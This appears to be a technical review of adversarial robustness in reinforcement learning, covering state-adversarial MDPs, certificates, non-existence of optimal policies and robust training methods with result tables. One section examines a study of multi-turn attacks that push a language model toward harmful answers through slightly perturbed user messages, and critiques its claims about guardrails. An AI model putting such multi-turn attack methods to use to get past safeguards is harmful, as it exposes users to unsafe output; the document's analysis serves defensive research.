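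4. It estimates the remaining average from sampled episodes and subtracts a margin for sampling error, so that the result holds with 99% confidence.

With 10,000 sampled episodes, the margin in the last step is about 1.6% of the range of the quantity being averaged.

The certificate covers a fixed starting state, a finite number of steps and one budget for the whole episode. Li and colleagues also assume that the adversary perturbs only the first observation, reasoning that the effects of this error continue through the episode. That reason alone isn't enough, because in the example with X, Y and Z, a lie at the start does harm only if a second lie follows. But the theorem behind Policy Smoothing makes the assumption much safer for agents with noisy observations.

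Li and colleagues tested the method on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with a noise level of 0.05 and budgets of up to 1. They used noise levels of 0.2 on CartPole and 0.5 on a machine-maintenance problem. When the budget limits the sum of the absolute errors, the distance in step 2 is the total variation distance, 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. On Lunar Lander, this distance is 0.38 for a budget of 0.05 and 0.95 for a budget of 0.2. At budgets of 0.2 or more, the certificate has to allow for an attack that makes almost every episode the worst possible one, so it can guarantee very little over most of the tested range.

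Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified limits than agents trained for the average return, especially for large budgets. On Lunar Lander, the limits rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The maintenance problem suggests a reason. Its best policy repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold, and a repair costs 2 if made early and 5 after a breakdown. A risk-averse agent sets a lower threshold, so a false reading of a worn machine is less likely to prevent the repair. If the threshold is too low, the agent makes so many unnecessary repairs that its certified limit falls.

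## Does a best policy against the optimal attacker exist?

A certificate describes only one policy, but a designer would rather find the policy with the highest worst-case value. Zhang and colleagues call a policy optimal if, from every state, its worst-case value is at least as high as any other policy's. An ordinary finite MDP always has an optimal policy, but they prove that some SA-MDPs have none. A best policy exists if the designer knows where the victim starts, though it may be very hard to find.

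### One response for several states

The optimal attack on a fixed victim is comparatively easy to find because the adversary can minimise over B(s) separately in each state. The observation it shows when the car is in the lane doesn't restrict what it may show when the car is on the verge.

The victim must instead pick one action distribution per observation, and that distribution applies in every true state that the adversary can disguise as that observation. On the two-position road, the victim must use the same distribution for a reading of "lane" whether the car is in the lane or on the verge, although it should hold in the lane and cross from the verge.

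It is tempting to treat the victim's problem like the adversary's and write a Bellman equation with a maximum over policies in front of the minimum:

V(s) = max_π min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σ_a π(a|ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

In the road example, this equation gives 10 for the lane and 9 for the verge, the same values as without an attack. It takes the maximum separately in each state, so it allows the program to hold on the reading "lane" when the car is in the lane and cross on the same reading when the car is on the verge, which no real policy can do.

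### Three states without a best policy

Zhang and colleagues prove their result using an MDP with three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions. The first action stays in the current state, and the second moves from S1 to S2, S2 to S3, or S3 to S1. The reward is 1 for moving from S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

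The paper's appendix lists different transitions, in which the first action leads from S2 to S3 and from S3 to S2. These are inconsistent with the paper's rewards, which are given for staying in S2 and S3. The version above reproduces every value in the appendix.

Without an attack, the best policy moves in S1 and stays in S2 and S3. It earns 1 at every step, so its value from any state is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary can reduce this value to 0. It shows S2 when the true state is S1, so the victim stays, and S1 when the true state is S2 or S3, so the victim moves. The victim earns 0 in every case.

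There are eight deterministic stationary policies. Six stay on some observations and move on others, so the adversary can always trigger the wrong action, and their worst-case value is 0 in every state. The other two ignore the observation.

| Policy | Worst case from S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
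| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The table proves Theorem 3 of the 2020 paper, which states that in some SA-MDPs, no deterministic policy does as well as a certain random policy in every state. Tossing a coin guarantees 50 from all three states, while every deterministic policy guarantees less than 50 from at least one of them. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any given random one.

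By Theorem 4, a best stationary policy need not exist, even if the victim may randomise. If one existed, it would have to match the policy that always stays, which is worth 100 from S2. A value of 100 requires a reward of 1 at every step, so the victim must never move while it is in S2. The adversary can show any of the three observations there, so the victim must stay on all three. But then it also stays in S1 forever and earns 0, while the coin earns 50, so it is not the best policy from S1.

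The two-state road example is enough to prove both theorems. The program that always holds is worth 10 from the lane and 0 from the verge, and the one that always crosses is worth 5.26 and 4.74. Against the adversary, the two deterministic policies that react to the reading are worth only 1 and 0. None of these four deterministic policies matches the coin's 5.5 and 4.5 from both positions. A best policy would need to be worth 10 from the lane, which only the program that always holds achieves, and that program is worth less than the coin from the verge.

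### Choosing a starting point

The conflict disappears if the designer only has to do well for one distribution of starting states. In a finite problem, a best stationary policy then exists. A stationary policy is a list of action distributions, one per observation, and the set of all such lists is compact (closed and bounded). For each deterministic rule ν, the value of π∘ν solves a set of linear equations whose coefficients vary continuously with π, so the value is also continuous in π. There are finitely many such rules, so the minimum value over them is continuous too and attains its maximum on the compact set of policies.

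This doesn't contradict Theorem 4, because the best policy depends on where the victim starts. In the three-state problem, a stationary victim loses nothing by ignoring its observations, since the adversary could show it the same one at every step. Only the probability of staying matters. If the victim always starts in S2, the best probability is 1, and the worst-case value is 100. If it always starts in S1, the best probability is about 0.9. The victim then usually leaves S1 within about 20 steps and spends long periods in S2 and S3, for a value of 60.7.

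This second policy is also worth 65.9 from S2 and 63.4 from S3, so it beats the coin from every state. The coin is enough for the proofs, but it is a poor defence even in the example it is known for.

Knowing that a best policy exists doesn't give us a way to find it. The earlier NP-hardness result of McMahan and colleagues also applies to finding approximately optimal defences, with or without memory.

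### What memory adds

A victim that knows its starting state and remembers its own actions can get the full 100 in this problem. The transitions are deterministic, so it can work out its current state without using its observations, and false ones cannot hurt it. From S1 it moves once to S2 and then stays there forever, and from S2 or S3 it stays from the beginning.

Zhang and colleagues suggested history-dependent policies as a possible way around Theorem 4. Kaplowitz and colleagues used the same three states in 2026 to show that even with memory, there may be no policy that is best from every state. A shortened version of the argument needs only the first step. One policy with memory gets 100 from S1 and another gets 100 from S2, so a policy that is best from every state would have to get 100 from both. That requires moving on the first step from S1 and staying on the first step from S2,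 whatever the victim observes. But the adversary can show S1 in both cases, and on the first step the victim has no history to tell them apart.

Their own proof is longer but establishes more. If a victim earns any reward from S1 when its observations are true, it must at some point have a positive chance of moving after observing only S1. An adversary can show the same observations to that victim when it is really in S3. The victim then risks leaving S3 and losing reward, so its worst-case value from S3 is below 100.

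Memory can still improve the guarantee when the victim doesn't know its starting state. The following victims ignore all observations, so their values are the same under every attack. Each moves a set number of times and then stays forever.

| Moves before staying | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| One | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Two | 99.01 | 0 | 99 |
| None, one or two, picked at random | 66.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |

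The last victim guarantees 66.3 from every state, while the stationary policy that stays with probability 0.9 guarantees only 60.7. No victim can guarantee more than 66.7. If all three starting states are equally likely and the adversary always shows the same observation, the victim remains equally likely to be in each state whatever it does. Staying then earns 2/3 per step on average and moving earns 1/3, so the victim's average return over the three starts is at most 66.7.

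These figures assume that the victim doesn't see its rewards. If it did, it could stay for one step and check its reward. A reward of 0 would mean it was in S1, and it could then move to S2 and stay there, for a value of 99. From S2 and S3 it would still get 100. There would still be no best policy, since moving immediately from S1 is worth 100, but not knowing the start state would now lower its value by only one point.

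### A fixed adversary leaves the victim a POMDP

A victim that faces a fixed adversary has to solve a POMDP, not an MDP. The POMDP has the original MDP's states, actions, transitions and rewards. The adversary's rule ν determines the observations, so p(o|s) is 1 if o = ν(s) and 0 otherwise.

The difference arises because the adversary sees the true state and the victim doesn't. Suppose the car starts on the verge and the adversary always reports the lane. The program can't predict what will happen next from the current reading, but it can from its own past. A program with memory crosses once and then holds, for a return of 9, while a program without memory must respond the same way at every step and does best by crossing every time, for a return of 4.74.

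In the gridworld that Zhang and colleagues used in 2021, the victim earns 1 for reaching the target, which ends the game, and loses 1 each time it enters a trap. When the victim followed the policy that is best for true observations, the optimal attack repeatedly drove it into a trap.

They give the victim's reward under this attack as minus infinity, which must be the undiscounted total. With their γ of 0.9, a victim that loses at most 1 per step cannot have a discounted return below −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10.

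They then held this adversary fixed and computed a new victim policy with SARSOP, a program that finds approximate solutions to POMDPs. The new policy depends on past observations. They call it robust, but the calculation only makes it a good response to this one adversary, and a new adversary could be optimised against it.

### Computing an approximate equilibrium

Kaplowitz and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. They prove that one exists in every finite SA-MDP if the starting distribution is fixed and both sides may use their full history. They also prove that the victim's equilibrium strategies are exactly those with the highest worst-case value.

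In a game with a fixed number of steps, each side has finitely many complete plans, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to random mixtures of plans. Kuhn's theorem converts each mixture into random choices made one step at a time, which works because both sides remember everything they have seen and done. The proof for an endless game uses versions cut off after N steps. If rewards are at most R in absolute value, the cutoff changes any return by at most Rγ^N/(1 − γ), which is below 0.01 after 66 steps if R is 1 and γ is 0.9. As N grows, some sequence of equilibria of the shortened games converges to an equilibrium of the endless one.

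Revealing the victim's strategy π before the adversary chooses its attack therefore doesn't change the value of this game, as long as the victim's future random draws stay secret.

To compute such a pair, Kaplowitz and colleagues convert the SA-MDP into the one-sided game with half-steps described earlier, then adapt an existing algorithm called heuristic search value iteration:

1. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of the game for each belief about the true state.
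2. Starting from the initial belief, it solves a small one-step game with linear programming, using the current bounds as the values of what follows.
3. It moves to the next belief where the remaining gap between the bounds matters most, and repeats this down the tree.
4. It tightens the bounds at the beliefs it visited, and starts again until the gap at the initial belief is at most a chosen tolerance, which they call ε (not the perturbation budget).

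The lower bound comes from concrete victim strategies and the upper bound from concrete adversary strategies. When the algorithm stops, it can therefore return a strategy for each side such that neither can gain more than the tolerance by deviating. This gives the victim a guarantee that a learned attack does not.

The proof that the algorithm stops needs a spacing parameter that shrinks with (1 − √γ)². For γ = 0.999, a tolerance of 0.01 and a reward range of 1, the parameter must be below about 2.5 billionths. Kaplowitz and colleagues describe this condition as very conservative and report much faster convergence in practice.

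Their tests on randomly generated problems with four actions show how the cost grows with the number of steps.

| Steps | States in the tree | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 seconds |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.5 seconds |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52 seconds |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 2,200 seconds |

Adding two steps multiplies the time by 18 to 42. The ten-step run used 8.6 gigabytes of memory on a laptop, and Kaplowitz and colleagues say memory is the main constraint.

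### Does the adversary's memory lower the guarantee?

Kaplowitz and colleagues also built a two-step game to show that history matters. The victim first chooses A or B. After A, the world is in state L or M with equal probability, and after B it is in K or L. The adversary then reports a state, and the victim picks a final action.

| True state | Permitted reports | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
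|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | K, L | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| L | L, M | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| M | M, K | −2 | −2 | 0 |

An adversary with memory reports M in both possible states if the victim began with A, and L in both if it began with B. The report then carries no information about the state, so the victim can get at most 0, which it can guarantee by always finishing with B. An adversary without memory must use the same rule for state L after either first action, although the best report is M after A and L after B. Kaplowitz and colleagues calculate that the victim gets 0.25 in this case, and conclude that the victim is worse off when both sides have memory.

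The calculation lets the victim respond to an adversary that has already fixed its rule. In an SA-MDP, the victim commits first, so the difference disappears. A victim without memory responds to each report the same way after either opening. An adversary that knows these responses can report K as L, report M truthfully, and report L as whichever of L and M draws the worse response. This does at least as much damage as the adversary with memory, so the guarantee is again 0. The victim can get 0.25 only if the adversary commits first, or if the victim secretly picks a complete plan at random before the game begins.

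The victim strategy the paper lists for the game without memory is not an equilibrium strategy either. It starts with A, then plays A when the report is K, B when it is L, and C when it is M. An adversary that reports L as M and M as K limits it to −1.5.

The most realistic test used the first 12 decisions of the Atari game Freeway, each lasting 30 frames. From the game's standard start, a fixed sequence of actions was optimal, so false observations could do no harm, as with the three-state victim that knows where it is. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore searched for two starting screens similar enough for the adversary to show one in place of the other, and gave each a probability of one half.

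The victim's value was 0.857 without an adversary, 0.817 when both sides had memory and about 0.759 when neither did. Memory on both sides recovered almost 60% of the loss. Computing the solution took only about two seconds because the researchers had first merged all game states that behave identically. The method's success on a real game is encouraging, but results from two hand-picked starting screens are weak evidence of how much memory helps in a full game.

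Kaplowitz and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Han and colleagues that state-adversarial games with several agents need not have an optimal policy or a robust Nash equilibrium. The possible lack of an optimal policy is unsurprising, since a game in which only one agent's actions matter is an ordinary SA-MDP, which may not have one either.

### When neighbouring states need the same action

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* proves that a best policy does exist if permitted perturbations never change which actions are optimal. This policy is deterministic and stationary, is best from every state, and is the same policy that is best when observations are true.

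If the adversary shows ŝ in place of s, the victim picks an action that is optimal in ŝ. By assumption, that action is also optimal in s, so the victim keeps its full unattacked value from every state, and no policy can have a higher one. A slightly weaker condition is enough, namely that for each observation, one action is optimal in every true state that the adversary can disguise as that observation.

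Theorem 4 doesn't conflict with this result, because the three-state problem violates the theorem's assumption. The best action is to move in S1 and stay in S2, but the adversary can make the two states look alike. The road and gridworld problems also violate the assumption. In the gridworld, the policy that is best with true observations leads the agent into traps under attack.

It is harder to judge how often real tasks satisfy the assumption. It seems plausible for an Atari game with a budget of one brightness level, since two frames that require different actions usually differ by more than that. It can hardly hold everywhere for a robot with continuous measurements. If the robot should push left in some positions and right in others, states just on either side of the border between them are within any budget of each other.

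The paper gives theoretical and experimental support for treating such exceptions as minor. But a border can occupy little of the state space and still lie on the victim's usual route, like a fork in the road. If border states make up 1% of the victim's discounted visits and γ is 0.99, the linear bound on the loss is already high enough to include a total loss.

### Can a fixed safeguard give no guarantee?

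The non-existence theorem also appears in research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) study attacks that lead a model towards harmful answers over several turns. They describe the conversation as an SA-MDP and ask for the lowest probability, over all permitted attacks, that the model stays safe for k turns. The attacker may make each user message differ from a reference text by a few characters.

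In an appendix, they list the non-existence of optimal stationary policies among the key results of the 2020 paper, and infer that "static guardrails cannot guarantee robustness". This doesn't follow, because an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any starting state, while a guarantee is a lower limit on one policy's worst case. The coin-tossing victim's policy is static and guarantees 50 from every state, even though that problem has no optimal policy.

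Liu and colleagues also state that optimal policies must be history-dependent or randomised. Theorem 4 already allows randomised policies and shows that a best one may not exist. In some problems, such as those that satisfy the consistency assumption, a deterministic policy without memory is optimal.

Their own theorems also contradict the inference. If a fixed model stays safe in any one turn with probability at least p, from every safe state and under every permitted message, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least p^k. For p = 0.95 and ten turns, this gives the fixed model a modest guarantee of about 0.60.

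It is also doubtful whether Theorem 4 applies to their setting. In an SA-MDP, the victim cannot see the true state, and the false observation has no direct effect on the world. In their model, the response depends on both the state of the conversation and the new message, and the message helps determine the next state. The attacker's message is therefore a move in a game whose state both sides can see. If there are finitely many possible messages and responses, working backwards from turn k gives a response rule that is best from every state, provided the rule may depend on the number of turns left. The three-state argument could apply only if the model included a hidden fact, such as the user's real intention.

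Liu and colleagues report a certified probability of 0.55 that GPT-4o, an older model, stays safe over five turns. In scripted conversations that escalate step by step, they measured a rate of 78%. The certified figure is an estimate rather than a proven lower limit. It depends on the probability that a conversation keeps most of its distance from unsafe states in a turn. The theorem requires a lower limit on this probability over all states and permitted messages, but the procedure uses an average over 100 sampled pairs. An attacker would look for the worst pair, where the probability may be lower than the average.

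The empirical case against fixed safeguards is stronger. Liu and colleagues cite multi-turn attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time against models that were current when the attacks appeared. These results show that particular safeguards failed, and they would be equally strong evidence if every SA-MDP had an optimal policy.

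## Does limiting the action shift during training protect the agent?

Finding the best policy against an optimal attacker is NP-hard, but limiting the victim's action shift δ is easier. The value the victim loses is at most δ times a constant that does not depend on the policy, so reducing δ lowers the bound on the loss. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed training the agent to minimise the ordinary training loss plus κ times a penalty for large shifts, where κ is a weight that the designer chooses.

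### From the bound to a penalty

Zhang and colleagues add up the largest action shift in each state that the agent visited while collecting training data, and use the sum as the penalty. In each of these states, the program looks for the worst observation in B(s). The shift δ would make a poor penalty because it is a maximum over all states. No program can check every state of a robot, and each training step would correct only the worst one.

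For PPO, they use the KL divergence, which depends only on how far the mean action moves if the noise stays the same. Let μ_i(s) be the mean of the i-th component of the action and σ_i its standard deviation. The penalty is

½ Σ_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σ_i [(μ_i(ŝ) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i]²

If a false reading shifts the mean steering angle by 1 degree and σ is 2 degrees, that state adds 0.125 to the penalty. A 2-degree shift adds 0.5.

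DDPG agents add no noise, so the penalty uses the distance between the actions μ(s) and μ(ŝ) themselves:

√(2/π) (1/σ) Σ_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} ‖μ(ŝ) − μ(s)‖

Here π is the number 3.14, and σ is the noise that the designer would add to the finished controller.

For a DQN agent, the shift in a state is either 0 or 1, which gives training no gradient to follow. The penalty uses the action values Q instead. If a* is the preferred action at the true observation, each state contributes

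max { max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} max_{a ≠ a*} [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

The inner part is the largest lead any other action can gain over a*. Suppose the driving program should hold, but a false reading gives holding a value of 4 and crossing a value of 5. The state then contributes 1. Once holding leads by more than the small constant c under every permitted observation, the contribution stays at −c, so widening the lead further during training doesn't lower it.

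### What each replacement gives up

| Replacement | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Visited states instead of all states | The bound holds on average over the starting states, not from each one |
| States visited before the latest update | The bound needs an extra term for the change in the policy |
| KL divergence instead of total variation | The bound still holds but is looser |
| A gradient search for the worst observation | The search may miss it and underestimate the shift |
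| A tuned weight κ instead of the constant in the bound | The training objective is no longer a lower limit on the worst-case return |

A convex relaxation avoids the problem with the gradient search because it never underestimates the shift. The last replacement, of the true constant with κ, is the most serious, because with the true constant the agent would maximise a guaranteed minimum return under any permitted attack. At γ = 0.99, however, that constant is 20,000 times the largest reward, and Andam and colleagues explain that designers avoid such constants because they leave too little weight on the task. Zhang and colleagues tried values of κ from 0.003 to 1 for PPO.

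The DDPG penalty protects only the version of the controller with added noise. The DQN penalty measures how far the wrong action's estimated value exceeds the right action's, but the bound depends on how many actions the adversary can change. The penalty is therefore larger for one state where the wrong action leads by 3 than for two states where it leads by 0.5 each, even though the adversary can change twice as many actions in the second case.

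### The results of 2020

Zhang and colleagues compared the penalty with an older defence, which trains the agent on perturbed observations. The table gives the average return without an attack, followed by the return under the strongest of five attacks.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 / 733 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| Half the steps perturbed | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
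| Penalty, gradient search | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| Penalty, convex relaxation | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

On Humanoid, the penalty raised the return under attack almost sevenfold and also improved the unattacked return. The gradient search did better than the relaxation on all three robots, even though only the relaxation gives an upper limit on the shift. The relaxation did better for a DDPG agent balancing a pendulum, where it kept the full return of 1,000 under attack, compared with 423 for the gradient search.

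Training on perturbed observations lowered the agent's return even without an attack, but the experiment tested a weak version of this defence. PPO doesn't learn action values, so the attack used in training chose the observation with the lowest state value. An observation that suggests a bad position doesn't necessarily lead to a bad action, as Zhang and colleagues point out. On Walker2d, this attack lowered an ordinary agent's return only from 4,620 to 4,589, yet an agent trained under it performed very poorly.

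The defence also failed on Atari games, where the training attack targeted the action values directly. Perturbing half the frames during training lowered a DQN agent's unattacked score on Pong from 21 to 10.1 and left its score under attack at −21, the lowest possible. An agent trained with the penalty scored 21 whether or not it was attacked.

### Training against a learned adversary

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues returned to training under attack, this time with a learned adversary that improves along with the victim. Their method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), repeats two steps:

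1. The program freezes the adversary, lets the victim act on the false observations, and uses PPO to improve the victim.
2. It freezes the victim and uses PPO to improve the adversary, which earns the negative of the victim's reward.

While the adversary is fixed, the victim faces a POMDP, where memory can help. In the gridworld, a controller with only eight memory states earned nearly the full reward against a fixed adversary. Exact solutions are infeasible for simulated robots, so Zhang and colleagues gave the victim an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that carries information from one step to the next.

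Training the adversary and the victim in turn may never converge. On the two-position road, an adversary facing the careful policy learns to swap the readings. A victim without memory then learns the reversed rule, the adversary responds by reporting the truth, and the victim returns to the careful policy. If each side fully adapts to the other at every turn, the cycle never reaches the coin-tossing policy. Small updates may dampen such cycles, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

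The table shows the return of the median agent for each method under the strongest of six kinds of attack.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| Ordinary PPO, recurrent victim | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| Penalty | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| Alternation | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| Alternation, recurrent victim | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
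| Alternation, recurrent victim and penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

Memory alone did little, because a victim trained without an adversary gets no practice using its memory against one. Memory combined with alternation raised the return on every robot. Zhang and colleagues write that alternation without memory outperformed the penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but their table shows lower returns for alternation on both.

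Combining the penalty with alternation and memory gave the best result on every robot. Adding the penalty to the other two raised the return by more than 3,000 points on Ant but by only 20 on Walker2d, far too little to distinguish from chance. Without an attack, the return on Ant was 5,359 with the combination and 4,292 with the penalty alone.

### Fragile networks and fragile policies

Zhang and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing two weaknesses. A neural network may react strongly to tiny changes in its input that make no difference to the task. The policy itself may also be fragile, as the exactly computed one in the gridworld is.

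The penalty suits the first weakness because making the network respond alike to two observations does no harm when the same action is best for both. Ant's observation has 111 coordinates, so the adversary can combine many small changes, which may be why the penalty mattered so much there.

In the gridworld, neighbouring squares may require different moves. The penalty applies to necessary and accidental differences between actions alike, so it pushes the agent towards behaving the same way in both squares. A route that keeps away from the traps may be a better solution, because a wrong move on that route loses little reward. In the bound based on action values, the penalty reduces only the shift, whereas training under attack can also reduce the loss from a wrong action.

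This separation is an interpretation, because the robot experiments don't measure the two weaknesses separately. Training under attack can make a network smoother, and the penalty can change the agent's route.

When Zhang and colleagues raised κ in Hopper, the agent trained with the penalty alone never matched the return under attack of their recurrent agents trained by alternation. At κ = 1, its unattacked return was only 1,436, compared with 3,705 for the penalised agent in their main comparison. An extreme penalty would produce an agent that ignores its sensors, like the coin-tossing driver.

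### Does robustness have to cost return?

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* that much of this loss of return comes from the training process. They start from the earlier result that an agent can become robust without losing any return if permitted perturbations never change which action is best.

Training, however, improves a policy in small steps and can stop at any policy that no small change improves. Li and colleagues show how the strongest adversary creates more of these stopping points by lowering the return of fragile policies sharply and that of robust ones only slightly. A mediocre robust policy can therefore be surrounded by fragile policies that do worse under attack, even if a better robust policy lies beyond them. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, training ended at such a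 poor solution from about a third of the starting policies.

Their remedy, BAR-PPO, trains against a different adversary, which picks the observation with the largest KL divergence between the victim's action distributions. The 2020 penalty uses the same kind of observation but applies to the shift itself. BAR-PPO trains on the return that follows, so it doesn't penalize a harmless shift, such as passing a traffic island on the other side. It also includes some ordinary training on true observations.

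The table reports the median of 17 agents trained with each method. Each cell gives the agent's return without an attack, followed by its return under the strongest of six attacks. SA-PPO is the method that uses the 2020 penalty.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Strongest adversary | SA-PPO | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
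| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary cut the unattacked return by 32% on Hopper and 72% on HalfCheetah. BAR-PPO avoided most of that loss and did better under attack. Much of the gain comes from changing the adversary, since even without the ordinary training, BAR-PPO's unattacked return was 75% to 156% higher than with training against the strongest adversary.

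These results weaken the case for always training against the most damaging attack available. BAR-PPO agents still lost between 34% and 64% of their return under the strongest attack, so the results don't show that agents can become robust without sacrificing performance. Either training again didn't reach the best policy, or the perturbations do sometimes change the best action, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. On Ant, SA-PPO also did better than BAR-PPO under robust Sarsa and the learned attack of 2021, so BAR-PPO's lead there depends on the results under PA-AD.

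### Attacks that leave the task solvable

In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) also weaken the training adversary, but by different amounts in different states. Their example is a narrow bridge that the agent has to cross. On open ground, the agent can recover even if an attack removes nearly all the information in its observation. On the bridge, the same attack makes the task impossible, and the agent learns nothing from failing.

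They therefore require every attack to preserve a fraction α of the return at stake. Let Q_free be the best value the agent can reach without an attack, and Q_worst the best it can reach under the worst attack. An attack is permitted if an agent that has adapted to it can still reach at least

Q_worst + α (Q_free − Q_worst)

If Q_free is 10, Q_worst is 0 and α is 0.6, a value of 6 must remain within reach.

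The fraction also determines how much return the agent should give up for safety. When this lower limit is close to the value the agent reaches, a safer route is worthwhile if it raises the worst-case value by more than α/(1 − α) times the return it gives up without an attack. For example, a detour that gives up a return of 2 must raise the worst-case value by more than 3 at α = 0.6, but only by more than about 0.86 at α = 0.3.

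The best values under attack are unknown for a robot, so Schott and colleagues estimate them with neural networks and a slowly updated copy of the victim. In each state, the program tests 40 attack sizes and finds the largest one that appears to preserve enough return. It then draws a size at random, usually below that limit but sometimes above it so that the networks also learn about stronger attacks. The method therefore aims for the fraction α but does not guarantee it.

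The experiments used HalfCheetah, started from a trained SAC agent and continued training for 30 million steps, with three random seeds per setting. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained with one fixed attack size were robust mainly at that size. Agents trained with sizes drawn uniformly at random were robust to a wider range, but the agent with α = 0.6 got more reward at every attack size tested and without an attack.

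This suggests that the failures of 2020 also came from giving the training attack the same budget in every state. However, the evidence comes from one robot, and the comparison doesn't include the action-shift penalty. The main tests also use the same gradient attack as the training, so they provide little evidence of how the agent would fare against a learned adversary.

### A tolerance instead of a weight

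Andam and colleagues revisited the penalty in September 2026. They treat robust training as a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises its unattacked return while keeping its loss under attack below a tolerance. A standard way to solve such problems is to multiply the constraint violation by a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjust the weight during training. In these terms, the 2020 penalty uses a fixed multiplier κ.

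The RaC-SA method learns the multiplier. The designer sets the tolerance as a share of the agent's current return. After each batch, the program uses the average action shift to estimate the bound on the loss, then raises the multiplier if the bound exceeds the tolerance and lowers it otherwise. Training takes about 2.5 hours, compared with 2.2 for a fixed weight.

The table again gives returns without an attack and under the strongest of their 2,328 adversaries.

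| Robot | Fixed weight | Learned weight | Tolerance | Measured loss with learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 / 3,796 | 4,983 / 4,802 | 50% | 4% |
| Hopper | 3,555 / 1,129 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 20% | 53% |
| Walker2d | 6,129 / 401 | 5,763 / 3,866 | 10% | 33% |

The evidence for the fixed penalty has weakened considerably on Walker2d. With the same perturbation budget, agents trained with it had returns under attack of 2,468 in 2020 and 2,908 in 2021, but only 997 in the tests by Li and colleagues and 401 here. These are four different agents, so stronger attacks may not explain the whole decline. Andam and colleagues also shortlisted agents by their unattacked return, which favours small penalties.

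An action-shift penalty with a fixed weight can still work well when combined with another training method. WocaR-RL, which favours actions with a high estimated worst-case value, kept a reward of only 185 on Walker2d by itself. Adding the penalty raised this to 4,444. It also raised the reward of Radial, which trains on a pessimistic estimate of the action probabilities under attack, from 543 to 3,977.

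To explain these gains, Andam and colleagues derive new bounds that contain both the older method's objective and the action shift. For WocaR-RL, the new bound is equivalent to the old one, so it doesn't explain the measured improvement, though that improvement is real. The new bound's first term is the negative of the average worst-case advantage, divided by 1 − γ. By the performance-difference identity, this term equals the negative of the loss. The new bound is therefore loss ≤ −loss + 2 × (old limit), which simplifies to the old bound.

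The tolerance isn't a guarantee either, because RaC-SA leaves out the term for the change in the policy between updates. At γ = 0.99, that term could add 40 times the largest reward to the limit on the loss, even if an update shifts the action distribution by only 0.001 on average. A tolerance of 10% allows at most 10 times the largest reward. The program also estimates the largest reward from the current batch.

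In the last two columns of the table, the agent with the loosest tolerance lost the least, and the other two lost far more than their tolerances allowed. The comparison is rough because the constraint applies to discounted returns and the table lists undiscounted ones. Designers still have to tune the tolerance, much as they tuned κ. Under the robust Sarsa attack, RaC-SA on Walker2d had a return of 4,858 with a tolerance of 10% and 1,679 with 50%, but on HalfCheetah it did best with 50%.
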